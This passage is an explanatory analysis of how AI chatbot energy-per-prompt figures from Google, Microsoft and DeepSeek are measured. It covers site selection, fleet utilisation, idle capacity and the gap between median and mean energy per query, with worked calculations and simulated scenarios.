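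The spread of the distribution is σ. About two-thirds of the sites lie within a factor of e^σ of the median. For a σ of 0.18, that factor is about 1.2.

Economists already have the formula, because they often ask what share of all income goes to the poorest part of a population. According to *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019), the lowest fraction p of a log-normal population has this share of the total:

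share of the total = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse operation. For the lowest tenth, p is 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Dividing the share by 0.1 gives the average of the lowest tenth relative to the fleet average:

lowest tenth ÷ fleet average = Φ(−1.28 − σ) ÷ 0.1

With a σ of 0.18, the most efficient tenth of sites uses Φ(−1.46), or 7.2%, of the energy to serve 10% of the prompts. Its energy per prompt is therefore 72% of the average, or 0.10 Wh if the average is Google's 0.14 Wh.

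| σ | Two-thirds of sites lie within a factor of | Lowest tenth relative to fleet average | Fleet average understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 2.7 |

A σ of about 0.18 therefore reproduces Google's ratio, as does anything from 0.14 to 0.23 after allowing for rounding. This is a moderate spread, in which a site at the 90th percentile would use 1.6 times as much energy per prompt as a site at the 10th. A fleet with several generations of chips could easily vary that much even if every site were equally busy. The real distribution may not be log-normal, but the model shows that ordinary variation between sites could explain the 1.4 ratio.

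The size of the understatement depends on how uneven the fleet is. Suppose two companies both average 0.14 Wh per prompt for their accelerators, but one has a σ of 0.18 and the other a σ of 0.50. The first would report 0.10 Wh using Google's method, and the second would report 0.05 Wh. The company with the more uneven fleet would look twice as efficient, even though both use the same average electricity per prompt.

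The 10% cut-off also affects the result, but less. With a σ of 0.18, sampling only the most efficient 5% of sites would give 0.095 Wh, the most efficient quarter 0.11 Wh and the most efficient half 0.12 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10%.

### The effect of a lucky day

The same formula works when the differences between sites are pure chance. Suppose every data centre is equally efficient over the long run, but its energy per prompt varies randomly by about 5% from day to day. The lowest tenth of sites on any given day will still average 8.5% below the fleet average. With only 20 sites, the lowest two would be about 8% below it. The next day, those sites would be back at the average and others would be the lowest.

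Averaging over a month removes this error only if the list of sites stays the same. If Google drew up a new list every day, each day's figure would include sites that happened to look efficient that day, and the monthly figure would be too low by the same percentage.

Chance probably explains only a small part of Google's factor of 1.4. If the total σ is 0.18, including random daily variation of 5%, measuring the selected sites on a different day would raise the result from 0.101 to 0.103 Wh. With daily variation of 10%, it would rise to 0.112 Wh. Google hasn't published the daily variation, but it would have to be very large to produce most of the gap.

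### Weighting sites by the prompts they serve

The model assumed data centres of equal size. Real ones differ, and a fleet average has to take this into account. Here are three invented sites:

| Site | Prompts per day | Accelerator energy per prompt | Accelerator energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 million | 0.10 Wh | 8 MWh |
| B | 15 million | 0.20 Wh | 3 MWh |
| C | 5 million | 0.60 Wh | 3 MWh |
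| All | 100 million | 0.14 Wh | 14 MWh |

The fleet average is total energy divided by total prompts: 14 MWh ÷ 100 million = 0.14 Wh per prompt. The simple average of the three sites is 0.30 Wh, more than twice as much, because it gives the small, inefficient site C the same weight as site A. An unweighted average is too high when the largest sites are the most efficient, which isn't always the case.

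Google's fleet figures don't have this problem, because the company divides total energy by total prompts. Its web page also reports PUE as an energy-weighted average of all its data centres. Energy is the right weight there because PUE is a ratio to the energy used by the computing equipment, whereas energy per prompt must be weighted by the number of prompts. Weighting the three sites by energy instead would give 0.23 Wh.

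Weighting also affects the meaning of "the top 10%". Site A is one data centre in three but serves 80% of the prompts, so its 0.10 Wh describes the typical prompt rather well. Google's most efficient data centres could likewise serve much more or much less than 10% of Gemini's prompts. If Google's medians are treated as averages and these data centres served 10% of prompts, the accelerators at the other sites would have to average 0.144 Wh for the fleet to average 0.14 Wh. If they served half, the others would have to average 0.18 Wh.

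### Better ways to choose the sites

Supercomputing had a similar problem more than a decade ago. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, and its rules used to let operators measure a small part of the machine for a small part of the test. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) showed how much this could affect the results. Choosing the best time interval had lowered the measured power of TSUBAME-KFC, a Japanese cluster, by 10.9%, and could have improved the efficiency result of L-CSC, a German cluster, by 23.9%.

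Scogland and colleagues also found that an operator could search a cluster for processors with low voltage settings and measure only those. They recommended measuring power for the entire main phase of the test, on at least 16 nodes (the individual computers in a cluster) or 10% of them, whichever is more. The Green500 adopted these recommendations. Google's sample also covers 10%, but Scogland and colleagues based their estimate on nodes picked at random.

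Their formula for the size of a random sample works for data centres too:

n₀ = (1.96 × relative spread ÷ accepted error)²

n = n₀ × N ÷ (n₀ + N − 1)

N is the number of sites in the fleet, n is the number to measure, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If a company has 30 sites of equal size with a relative spread of 18% and accepts an error of 10%, n₀ is 12.4 and n is about 9. An estimate from three randomly chosen sites would usually be within about 20% of the true average, above or below. An estimate from the three most efficient sites would be about 27% too low on average. Scogland and colleagues warn that the formula is unsuitable for very skewed data or uneven workloads, so a real fleet might need a larger sample.

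Random sampling would suit an auditor who can inspect only a few sites, but Google has data for all of its machines and doesn't need a sample to find the average. Its 0.14 Wh figure is the accelerators' energy use across the fleet, so it is a better basis than the 0.10 Wh figure for working out how much the measurement boundary changes the estimate.

To imitate a busy benchmark, Google could choose sites by measured utilisation, for example the share of their capacity in use, before looking at their energy per prompt. The result would depend on how much of the variation between sites comes from utilisation. Suppose that, in the log-normal model with a σ of 0.18, utilisation follows a bell curve and busier sites tend to use less energy per prompt.

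| Share of the variation that utilisation explains | Accelerator energy at the busiest tenth of sites |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.10 Wh |
| Half | 0.11 Wh |
| A quarter | 0.12 Wh |
| None | 0.14 Wh |

The share refers to the variance of the logarithm of energy per prompt. If the busiest tenth of sites used 0.12 Wh, choosing busy sites would account for a factor of about 1.2, and the rest of the factor of 1.4 would have other causes. Busy sites may also have newer chips, so this comparison isolates the effect of utilisation only if the chips and models are the same.

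A third option is to choose the sites on one day and measure them on another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomised experiments, discusses the same idea for a related problem, the "winner's curse". The option that did best in a test was usually helped by luck, so its measured result is too good. According to the paper, using one part of the data to choose the winner and another to estimate its value removes this error. However, because each step uses only part of the data, the estimate is less precise and the wrong option may win. Swapping the two parts and averaging the results recovers some of the precision.

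Google could rank its data centres on odd days and measure the best ones on even days, then do the reverse. This would remove the effect of luck but keep every lasting difference between sites, such as newer chips. Alternating whole weeks might work better than alternating days, since a software fault or a surge in demand can last several days.

| How to choose the sites | What the result describes | What can still mislead |
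|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy per prompt, same day | The best sites on their best days | Luck, chips, model mix and prompt length |
| Lowest energy per prompt, measured on another day | The best sites on an ordinary day | Chips, model mix and prompt length |
| Highest measured utilisation | The busiest sites | Chips, model mix and prompt length, if they differ at busy sites |
| At random | The fleet average | Chance, if the sample is small |

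Google could isolate the effect of utilisation by comparing busy and quiet hours for one model on one type of chip, with prompts of similar length. It already collects hourly power readings, so much of the data should exist. It would also need to publish token counts, because people may ask for longer answers at some hours than at others.

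## From a busy server to a fleet with quiet hours and spare machines

A company that meters its whole fleet captures the energy used in quiet hours and by spare machines. Everyone else has to start from a busy server and estimate what the rest of the fleet adds, usually by multiplying the busy server's energy by a "fleet factor". Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft use a factor of 1.31, which would raise their median of 0.31 Wh per query to about 0.41 Wh. Whether 1.31 is high enough depends mostly on how busy real fleets are over a whole day.

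### Why fleets can't run at benchmark load

Demand on a real service varies with the time of day, so its servers are not constantly busy as they are in a saturated benchmark. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, simulated a data centre using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where requests climb after 9 a.m., fall after 10 p.m. and are lower at weekends. They added seasonal changes from their own supercomputing centre. In their quietest scenario, an average of 20% of the servers were in use over the year, with a peak of 50%. A fleet just large enough for that peak would have only 40% of its servers in use on average.

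A company with users on several continents can leave less of its fleet idle, because one region's night is another's day. Suppose demand in two equally large regions swings smoothly between 50% and 100% of its peak, with the peaks twelve hours apart. Separate fleets would each need enough machines for their own region's peak. Demand on a shared fleet would be constant, so it would need 25% fewer machines than the two separate fleets combined, though some requests would have to travel a long way.

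Operators also need a reserve for random spikes, and small services need proportionally more of it. If requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number in progress usually varies by about the square root of its average. An operator that wants room for three times that variation needs the following capacity:

| Average requests in progress | Capacity needed | Average load |
|---|---|---|
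| 10 | about 20 | 51% |
| 100 | 130 | 77% |
| 1,000 | about 1,095 | 91% |

Real traffic comes in larger bursts than this. When Lei and colleagues replayed request records from two Azure services, GPUs used 17% of their energy waiting for requests with the chat service's traffic and 65% with the coding service's.

Operators also need spare capacity to cover failures. A service split evenly between two data centres can survive the loss of one only if each stays at or below half its capacity. With five sites, each can run at up to 80%. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) describes this kind of reserve as necessary to meet a promised service level, not as engineering waste.

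Response-time limits lower the output of busy machines. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens a second, against a peak of 2,965 across all tested configurations. For the H100, a version of the same chip with less memory, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per GPU at the same speed per user and a peak of 1,376. The peaks may come from tests with other prompt and answer lengths, so the response-time limit may not explain all of the threefold and nineteenfold differences.

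Finally, some models have hardly any users but must stay loaded. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,000 rarely used AI services at the Chinese company Ant Group. These services held about 4,000 GPUs, and about 3,000 of them received no real requests. Ant keeps the unused services running for later tests and in case it needs to return to an earlier version. The researchers deliberately picked quiet services, so the proportions don't describe Ant's whole fleet.

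A rough calculation shows how much energy such a service can use per request. The study only included services that received at most one request every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, on the day of selection, and these held four GPUs on average. Microsoft assumes that an idle server with eight H100s draws 2.7 kilowatts, so four GPUs and their share of the server would draw 1.35 kilowatts. At 180 requests an hour, idle power alone would come to 7.5 Wh per request, 24 times Microsoft's median for a whole query. Ant uses a different chip, the H20, so its real figure will differ.

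### Microsoft's model of a busy server

Oviedo and colleagues calculate the energy of a query from four quantities:

energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

Dividing the output tokens by the server's total throughput gives the query's share of the server's time. The 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds into watt-hours.

- **Server power.** A server with eight H100s has a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The model centres its power on 70% of that, or 7.14 kilowatts, and mostly varies it between 40% and 90%.
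- **Throughput.** The number of tokens per second comes from published benchmarks of fully loaded servers.
- **Answer length.** The median is 300 tokens, and half of all answers have between 129 and 618. The main analysis assumes a prompt of 500 tokens.
- **PUE.** Most values lie between 1.05 and 1.40.

Llama 3.1 405B generates 2,050 tokens a second in one benchmark. At 7.14 kilowatts and a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer uses 1.2 × 7.14 × 300 ÷ (2,050 × 3.6) = 0.35 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues repeat the calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE, and get a median of 0.39 Wh for this model. Their headline figure of 0.31 Wh comes from sampling the results for three models with more than 200 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and a 253-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

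The simulation accounts for uncertainty about power and PUE, but not for a server with too few requests to saturate it. When it draws a power of 40%, it still uses the token rate of a saturated server. Oviedo and colleagues tested a version in which power rises with throughput, and the median went up by only 3%. But that version also uses throughput from saturated servers, so it doesn't test the effect of light traffic.

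The throughput data may be a larger source of error. For Llama 3.1 405B with 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, Microsoft's list contains two results, 2,050 and 3,662 tokens a second, both from servers with eight H100s and 8-bit weights. Using the higher one in the example would lower the answer's energy from 0.35 to 0.20 Wh, a factor of 1.8, which is more than the entire fleet factor.

### The fleet factor of 1.31

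Oviedo and colleagues apply the fleet factor only when they add up the energy of a large deployment. It has three parts:

1.08 × 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.31

The factor of 1.08 accounts for uneven demand, on the assumption that load varies between 50% and 100% over the day and averages 75%. At 75% load, the load formula gives 8% more energy per query than at full load. Because the formula is a straight line, any other daily pattern with the same average would also give 1.08.

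One factor of 1.10 covers the network between servers. In a reference design, Nvidia attributes about 8% of the equipment's peak power to switches, and Oviedo and colleagues round this up to 10%. The other factor of 1.10 covers spare machines. They compare it with a fleet-wide value of 8% from another source, apparently Google's study, but in Google's breakdown data centre overhead accounts for 8% and idle machines for 10%.

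The result changes considerably with the average load:

| Average load | Factor for uneven demand | Whole fleet factor | Microsoft's 0.31 Wh becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.08 | 1.31 | 0.41 Wh |
| 50% | 1.24 | 1.50 | 0.46 Wh |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.64 | 0.51 Wh |
| 30% | 1.56 | 1.88 | 0.58 Wh |
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.37 | 0.73 Wh |

The 40% row matches the Azure request pattern in Vercellino and colleagues' simulation if the operator keeps enough servers for the annual peak and never uses them for anything else. A large operator would probably reassign some servers in quiet seasons, which would raise the average load.

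Microsoft's calculation is also inconsistent about server power. The fleet factor assumes that a fully loaded server draws 11.3 kilowatts, but the 0.31 Wh estimate assumes 7.14 kilowatts. If idle power is still 2.7 kilowatts, it makes up a larger share of the lower figure, so idling raises the factor more. With 7.14 kilowatts throughout, the whole factor is 1.36 at an average load of 75%, 1.67 at 50% and 2.28 at 30%.

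The 10% allowance for spare machines, by contrast, may be too high. If it means 10% more servers, and these sit idle at 2.7 kilowatts while the others average 9.15, they add only about 3% to the energy. Adding 10% to the energy would take about a third more servers. Reducing this part of the factor to 1.03 would lower the total from 1.31 to 1.22.

A factor between 1.2 and 1.7 therefore seems plausible for a large, well-run service. The value of 1.31 is reasonable but was not measured. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) uses it unchanged in its model and calls its demand and redundancy parts illustrative assumptions, so that paper is not additional evidence for the value.

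The factor matters for Microsoft's comparison with Google. Oviedo and colleagues compare their 0.31 Wh with Google's 0.24 Wh and treat the two as consistent, but only Google's figure includes idle machines. A fairer comparison would add the allowances for uneven demand and spare machines to Microsoft's figure but leave out the network, which Google excludes. That gives 0.31 × 1.08 × 1.10 = 0.37 Wh. Google's 0.24 Wh still falls within the middle half of Microsoft's results after the same adjustment, but that range is too wide to be a strict test of whether the two estimates agree.

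### A simulated data centre at four levels of use

Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States simulated a 1-megawatt data centre answering coding and conversation prompts with Llama 3 70B. They measured the power drawn by a server with four H100s at different request rates, then used the results to simulate a year of operation for 284 such servers, minute by minute. Utilisation here means the share of servers in use, regardless of how hard each one is working.

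They don't give energy per prompt, but dividing average power by completed prompts per second gives it:

| Servers in use | Prompts submitted per day | Average power | Completed prompts per second | Prompts not completed | Energy per completed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 million | 0.26 MW | 3,430 | 0% | 0.021 Wh |
| 40% | 600 million | 0.39 MW | 6,950 | 0% | 0.016 Wh |
| 60% | 930 million | 0.53 MW | 10,490 | 3% | 0.014 Wh |
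| 80% | 1.42 billion | 0.66 MW | 14,010 | 15% | 0.013 Wh |

These figures cover the processors and GPUs but not cooling. A PUE of 1.2 would raise each of them by 20% without changing the ratios.

A prompt uses 1.6 times as much energy when 20% of the servers are in use as when 80% are. Going from 20% to 40% cuts energy per prompt by 26%. Going from 60% to 80% cuts it by only 7% and raises the share of prompts the data centre can't complete from 3% to 15%. Few operators would accept that many failures for such a small saving, so a fixed fleet with this demand pattern will usually stay well below 80%.

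The simulation divides the requests among just enough servers to keep responses fast and leaves the others idle. That is the case in which the load formula works, so the simulation doesn't independently confirm the formula.

The simulated idle power is probably too low for a live service as well. Each idle server draws 420 watts, based on 72.5 watts per GPU. Vadari measured almost exactly that per-GPU figure on an H100 with nothing running, but a GPU with a program connected drew about 122 watts. Using the higher value raises energy per prompt to 0.025 Wh when 20% of the servers are in use but leaves it at 0.013 Wh when 80% are, so the ratio between the two grows from 1.6 to 1.9.

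The absolute values are less reliable than the ratios. The simulation allows each server up to 100 coding prompts or 50 conversation prompts a second. These limits come from tests with only 1,000 prompts, which all arrive within 20 seconds at 50 a second, so a long queue has little time to form. In a separate three-minute test, power had already levelled off at 25 prompts a second. If the servers couldn't complete many more than that in continuous operation, the real energy per prompt would be at least twice the simulated value.

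### One day of DeepSeek's production service

DeepSeek published some of the few available figures for a working fleet. They cover its V3 and R1 models for 24 hours from noon China time on 27 February 2025. According to a copy of the disclosure on Atlas Cloud's website, the service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at its peak. Each had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

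The average number of servers running DeepSeek's service was 82% of the peak, a much smaller swing than in the simulated data centre. DeepSeek ran the service on fewer servers at night and used the others for research and training. If it had left them idle, an average of 51 servers drawing 2.7 kilowatts each would have added about 9% to the service's electricity use, assuming each server in use drew 7.14 kilowatts.

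The server count doesn't show how busy the remaining machines were. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a list of its published software and results, gives rates of 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second per server. At those rates, generating the day's output would take 131 servers running around the clock, and processing the input would take another 95. The total of about 227 matches the average number in use, so the rates must be averages that already include those servers' quieter periods.

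A benchmark by developers of the serving program SGLang offers a rough comparison with DeepSeek's production servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports that each server generated 22,300 output tokens a second, and DeepSeek's production rate was 66% of that. For input, the benchmark reached 52,300 tokens a second per server. DeepSeek's figure was 73,700, but that includes tokens whose results it had already stored. Without them, its rate was about 32,200, or 62% of the benchmark's. Low traffic may explain some of the gap, but the chips and prompt lengths also differed.

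DeepSeek didn't publish its electricity use. At Microsoft's assumed 7.14 kilowatts per server and a PUE of 1.2, the day's service would have used about 47 megawatt-hours, or 0.08 Wh for every 300 output tokens. If every server had drawn its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts all day, the figure would have been 0.12 Wh. Both figures include the energy for processing the prompts.

Microsoft's estimate for a typical DeepSeek-R1 query is 0.63 Wh, at least five times as much, even though it assumes a saturated server. The main reason is lower throughput per GPU. Microsoft's benchmark data for R1 go up to 1,300 tokens a second on ten H100s, or 130 per GPU. DeepSeek's fleet averaged about 1,070 output tokens a second per GPU over the whole day, including the GPUs that only processed prompts.

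DeepSeek spread each model over many servers and delivered text at only 20 to 22 tokens a second, which allows large batches. A fleet with quiet hours but much better software can therefore use much less energy per answer than the amount calculated for saturated servers. Here, outdated throughput data caused a far larger error than the fleet factor plausibly could.

### When a desktop seems to beat an H100 server

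*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) compares a Mac Studio desktop computer with a server containing two H100s for running models of around 671 billion parameters for an organisation's own use. At 30% utilisation, meaning that a machine spends 30% of its time answering queries, the paper estimates 19 Wh per query for the desktop and 37 Wh for the server. The appendix presents this comparison as a scenario, not a measurement, but it is a good example of how a utilisation argument can go wrong.

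The server figure doesn't follow from its own formula. Leitch assumes 5,600 watts when busy, 2,500 watts when idle and five seconds per query:

(0.3 × 5,600 + 0.7 × 2,500) × 5 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 0.3 = 15.9 Wh

With this correction alone, the server would beat the desktop. But the desktop figure has a problem too, because it charges the Mac's full 140 watts for the 70% of the time when it is idle. Leitch puts its idle power at only 25 watts. Treating both machines in the same way gives 8.3 Wh for the desktop, which takes 150 seconds per query:

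(0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 25) × 150 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 0.3 = 8.3 Wh

The desktop again does better, by a factor of 1.9. This is close to the ratio Leitch published, but only because the two errors nearly cancel.

The desktop uses less energy than the server at every load, and low utilisation only widens the gap. Under the same assumptions, the desktop uses 5.8 Wh at full load and the server 7.8 Wh, a 1.3-fold difference. At 30% utilisation, the difference is 1.9-fold.

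The assumed five seconds per query matters more. At 30% utilisation, the server would match the desktop if each query took 2.6 seconds of server time. Leitch assumes 800 output tokens per query, which would take 0.6 seconds at the 1,300 tokens a second implied by Microsoft's data for DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar size. Ten H100s that draw 8.75 kilowatts when busy and 3.4 kilowatts when idle would then use about 2.8 Wh per query at 30% utilisation, a third of the desktop's energy.

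The hardware assumptions are also doubtful. Two H100s have 160 GB of memory, but the best-performing local model in Leitch's tests needs about 250 GB, so it wouldn't fit. Leitch also compares whole fleets for 100,000 queries a day and estimates that 174 desktops would be needed. At 150 seconds per query, that is enough only if every desktop runs around the clock. If they were busy 30% of the time, the organisation would need about 580.

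### What operators do about idle capacity

Operators can give idle machines other work, as DeepSeek does at night. This suits jobs that can wait, such as training or processing a large collection of documents. In the university cluster that Lei and colleagues monitored, GPUs processing large document collections used about 7% of their energy while idling with a program loaded, compared with 48% for GPUs serving live requests.

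The difficulty is getting lent machines back in time to answer new requests. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to the Ant services that had traffic, which held 1,100 GPUs. They treated a service as idle after a set time without requests and calculated how much GPU time it could lend without breaking its response-time targets. With a waiting time of 60 seconds for every service, other work could use 38% of all GPU time. Choosing the best waiting time for each service raised this to 46%.

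Both results assume that an idle model can be running again within about five seconds. Ant's system does this by moving the idle model's weights into the server's ordinary memory. It frees the GPUs in about one second and brings a large model back in about four, whereas starting that model from scratch takes more than four minutes. With a 240-second restart, only about 8% of GPU time would be available, even with the best waiting time for each service.

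Under the 60-second rule, periods longer than an hour made up 59% of idle GPU time, but the typical idle period lasted only about a minute. The original service reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day, interrupting the work that had borrowed it. In a four-hour test on one server, pausing that work and resuming it later produced 22% more tokens than restarting the interrupted requests.

Shi and colleagues call their fleet results upper bounds. They assume that there is always enough other work and that all copies of a service are idle at the same time, and they choose the best waiting times with hindsight. The five-second return is also optimistic, because the slowest 1% of live requests in the four-hour test waited at least 10 seconds for the first token.

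Operators can also pool requests on fewer machines, or add and remove machines as demand changes. Lei and colleagues found that concentrating traffic on fewer GPUs saved energy but slowed responses. They also warn that a system that quickly adds GPUs to protect response times can keep more of them active and use more electricity.

Moving a model out of GPU memory may not save much electricity by itself. If the program keeps its connection to the GPU open, the chip can stay at the higher idle power that Vadari measured. To save that electricity, the operator has to either close the program, which makes the next start slow again, or switch the machine off.

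Lending the GPU to another job doesn't lower the data centre's electricity use either, and usually raises it, because a working GPU draws more power than an idle one. But it lets the operator do the same total work with fewer machines. The chatbot's energy per query also falls, because the energy used in the borrowed hours now counts towards the other job.

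## Median, average and total energy across a fleet's queries

Google's 0.24 Wh and Microsoft's 0.31 Wh are both medians, so multiplying either one by a number of queries doesn't give the electricity those queries use. The median is the middle value in a list of all queries ordered by energy. The mean, or average, is the total energy divided by the number of queries, so multiplying it by that number gives the total again:

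total energy = mean energy per query × number of queries

The median has no such formula, because it stays the same however much energy the queries above it use.

Suppose 60% of prompts use 0.24 Wh each and 40% use 2 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh because more than half of the prompts use that amount. The mean is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.944 Wh, so a million prompts use 944 kWh. Multiplying the median by a million would give 240 kWh, about a quarter of the true total.

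The mean and median also respond differently to changes in the heavy prompts. If those prompts doubled to 4 Wh each, the mean would rise to 1.74 Wh and the median would stay at 0.24 Wh. If their share grew from 40% to 51%, the median would rise from 0.24 to 2 Wh, while the mean would rise only to 1.14 Wh.

### How Google finds the middle prompt

Google doesn't publish a median of individually measured prompts. Elsworth and colleagues work with averages for whole models:

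1. They calculate each model's average energy per prompt for the day.
2. They rank the models from the lowest average to the highest.
3. They add up the share of prompts that each model serves, in that order, until they reach 50%.
4. They take the average of the model that serves this middle prompt.

For a monthly figure, such as the 0.24 Wh for May 2025, they do the same with the month's data. Here is an invented chatbot with three models:

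| Model | Share of prompts | Running total | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.10 Wh |
| B | 45% | 75% | 0.24 Wh |
| C | 25% | 100% | 1.50 Wh |

Model B serves the middle prompt, so the published figure would be 0.24 Wh. The mean across all prompts is 0.51 Wh.

B's average includes B's long answers, so Google's method accounts for variation within the middle model but not for model C's high energy use. If Gemini ran on a single model, Google's "median" would be the mean, and multiplying it by the number of prompts would give the right total. A true median of individual prompts could well be lower than Google's figure. For example, if B served every prompt, energy were proportional to answer length, and lengths followed the distribution that Microsoft assumes, half of all prompts would use less than 0.17 Wh.

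Google hasn't published the mean, and the 0.24 Wh figure sets only a lower limit on it. At least half of all prompts go to the middle model, which averages 0.24 Wh per prompt, or to models with a higher average, so the mean must be at least 0.12 Wh.

### The case for leaving out the outliers

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median over the mean because they wanted a figure that represents a typical user and allows comparisons over time. They found that a few prompts use far more energy than the rest, partly because of high token counts and poorly utilised models. The mean is sensitive to these outliers, which they found change a lot from one period to another.

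The median is sensible for telling someone what an ordinary prompt uses. In the three-model example, no model averages close to 0.51 Wh. But the fleet's total consumption includes the outliers. Mytton accepts the median but warns that, without high percentiles such as the 90th or 99th, it could hide the worst-case load. Joshi (2025), in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, argues that Google could easily have published the range, the skew, the average and the median, or even the whole dataset. Google's reason for choosing the median doesn't explain why it withheld the mean, which it could calculate from the same data.

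A fleet-wide median can also be correct and still leave out much of the energy that poorly utilised models waste. A model with few users and mostly idle machines will probably rank near the top of Google's list, where its exact energy use can't affect the median. For Ant Group's rarely used services, a rough estimate of idle energy alone was 7.5 Wh per request. If 1% of a chatbot's prompts used that much and the other 99% used 0.24 Wh, the mean would be 0.31 Wh, about 30% above the median.

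### Microsoft's billion queries

Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. That is 2.4 times their median of 0.31 Wh. Part of the gap comes from the fleet factor of 1.31, which they apply only to totals. Without it, the average is about 0.56 Wh, still 1.8 times the median.

Most of that factor of 1.8 comes from answer length. The simulation draws lengths from an exponential distribution, in which short answers are common and a few are very long. The mean of an exponential distribution is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens gives a mean of about 430. The remaining factor of 1.25 presumably comes from mixing three models with different energy use and from variation in server power and PUE.

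Oviedo and colleagues also model a service in which 10% of queries are long, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens. Total energy use rises from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh. By subtraction, the long queries average about 10 Wh each, including the fleet factor, and use around 60% of the electricity. The median would rise only from 0.31 to about 0.36 Wh, assuming that ordinary queries follow a log-normal distribution and nearly all the long queries use more energy than the median query.

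The distinction also matters for Altman's 0.34 Wh, which he called an average. If he meant the mean, it should be compared with Microsoft's mean of 0.56 Wh, not its median of 0.31 Wh, and the two companies' estimates are further apart than they seem. Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. At a mean of 0.34 Wh, those would use 0.85 GWh a day. If 0.34 Wh is a median and ChatGPT's queries are as skewed as those in Microsoft's model, the total would be about 1.5 GWh a day.

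### A simulated university

In November 2026, Garland and Heneghan of Griffith University in Australia used a two-part model to estimate the error an institution makes when it multiplies a typical energy figure by the number of prompts its users type.

In the first part, Garland and Heneghan calculate the energy of one request from its input and output tokens, the speed at which Nvidia H200 servers process them, and the power those servers draw. They then apply PUE and Microsoft's fleet factor. The designs of commercial models are secret, so they use four stand-ins based on large open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. In the second part, they simulate a year at a university with 20,000 students, varying how many people use AI, how many messages those people send, what kinds of tasks they set, and how many extra model calls their tools make.

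| Task | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.26 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Long document | 0.32 Wh | 0.17 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.46 Wh | 0.21 Wh |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.86 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
| Reasoning | 1.60 Wh | 0.85 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 5.46 Wh | 2.42 Wh |
| All requests | 0.80 Wh | 0.30 Wh |

Across all requests, the mean energy use is 2.7 times the median. The 10% of requests that use the most energy account for 58% of the total, and the top 1% for 23%. The mix of chat and reasoning requests explains only part of this skew, because the mean is about twice the median within each kind of task.

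For 100 requests, multiplying by the median gives 30 Wh and multiplying by the mean gives 80 Wh. A student who asks 100 ordinary chat questions would use about 26 Wh, which is close to the median-based estimate. That estimate is far too low for a university whose other users are working through long reasoning problems.

### Skew and hidden calls

In Garland and Heneghan's scenario for present-day use, people at the university type 17.17 million messages a year. Multiplying these by the median gives 5.1 MWh, but the model's total is 17.3 MWh, or 3.4 times as much. Their results make it possible to split this gap into three factors, and to do the same for two scenarios with heavier use:

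| Source of the gap | 2026, observed use | 2026, institution-supported use | 2030, high integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean instead of median | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| All model calls instead of typed messages | 1.13 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| Calls that use more energy than the overall mean | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.57 |
| Combined | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |

For present-day use, skew accounts for about 81% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Hidden calls, which agents and tools make without the user typing anything, contribute much less because they add only 13% to the number of calls. They also explain only part of the factor of 1.12. Conversations use about 87% of the electricity, or 0.88 Wh per typed message, so the university's users also set somewhat heavier tasks than the reference mix.

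In the 2030 scenario, skew accounts for only 36% of the gap. There are more than twice as many calls as typed messages, and many of the extra calls carry long documents or the results of earlier steps. Agents use about 78% of the electricity.

The present-day result is more convincing than the 15-fold one, which depends on guesses about how people will use agents in 2030 and assumes no improvement in efficiency. The present-day total is still uncertain, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 3.1 and 47.1 MWh. Garland and Heneghan checked the model's processing speeds against 13 benchmark results they hadn't used to calibrate it, and the speeds were within a factor of two of 12 of them.

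Their median is also close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which supports the estimates for the middle of the distribution. But most of the energy is in the tail, and there is no comparable operator data to test the estimates there. The shares of each task are also assumptions. Deep problem solving, for example, is assumed to make up between 2% and 10% of the university's typed messages. It adds 0.11 Wh to the mean at 2% and 0.55 Wh at 10%.

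### One typed prompt, many model calls

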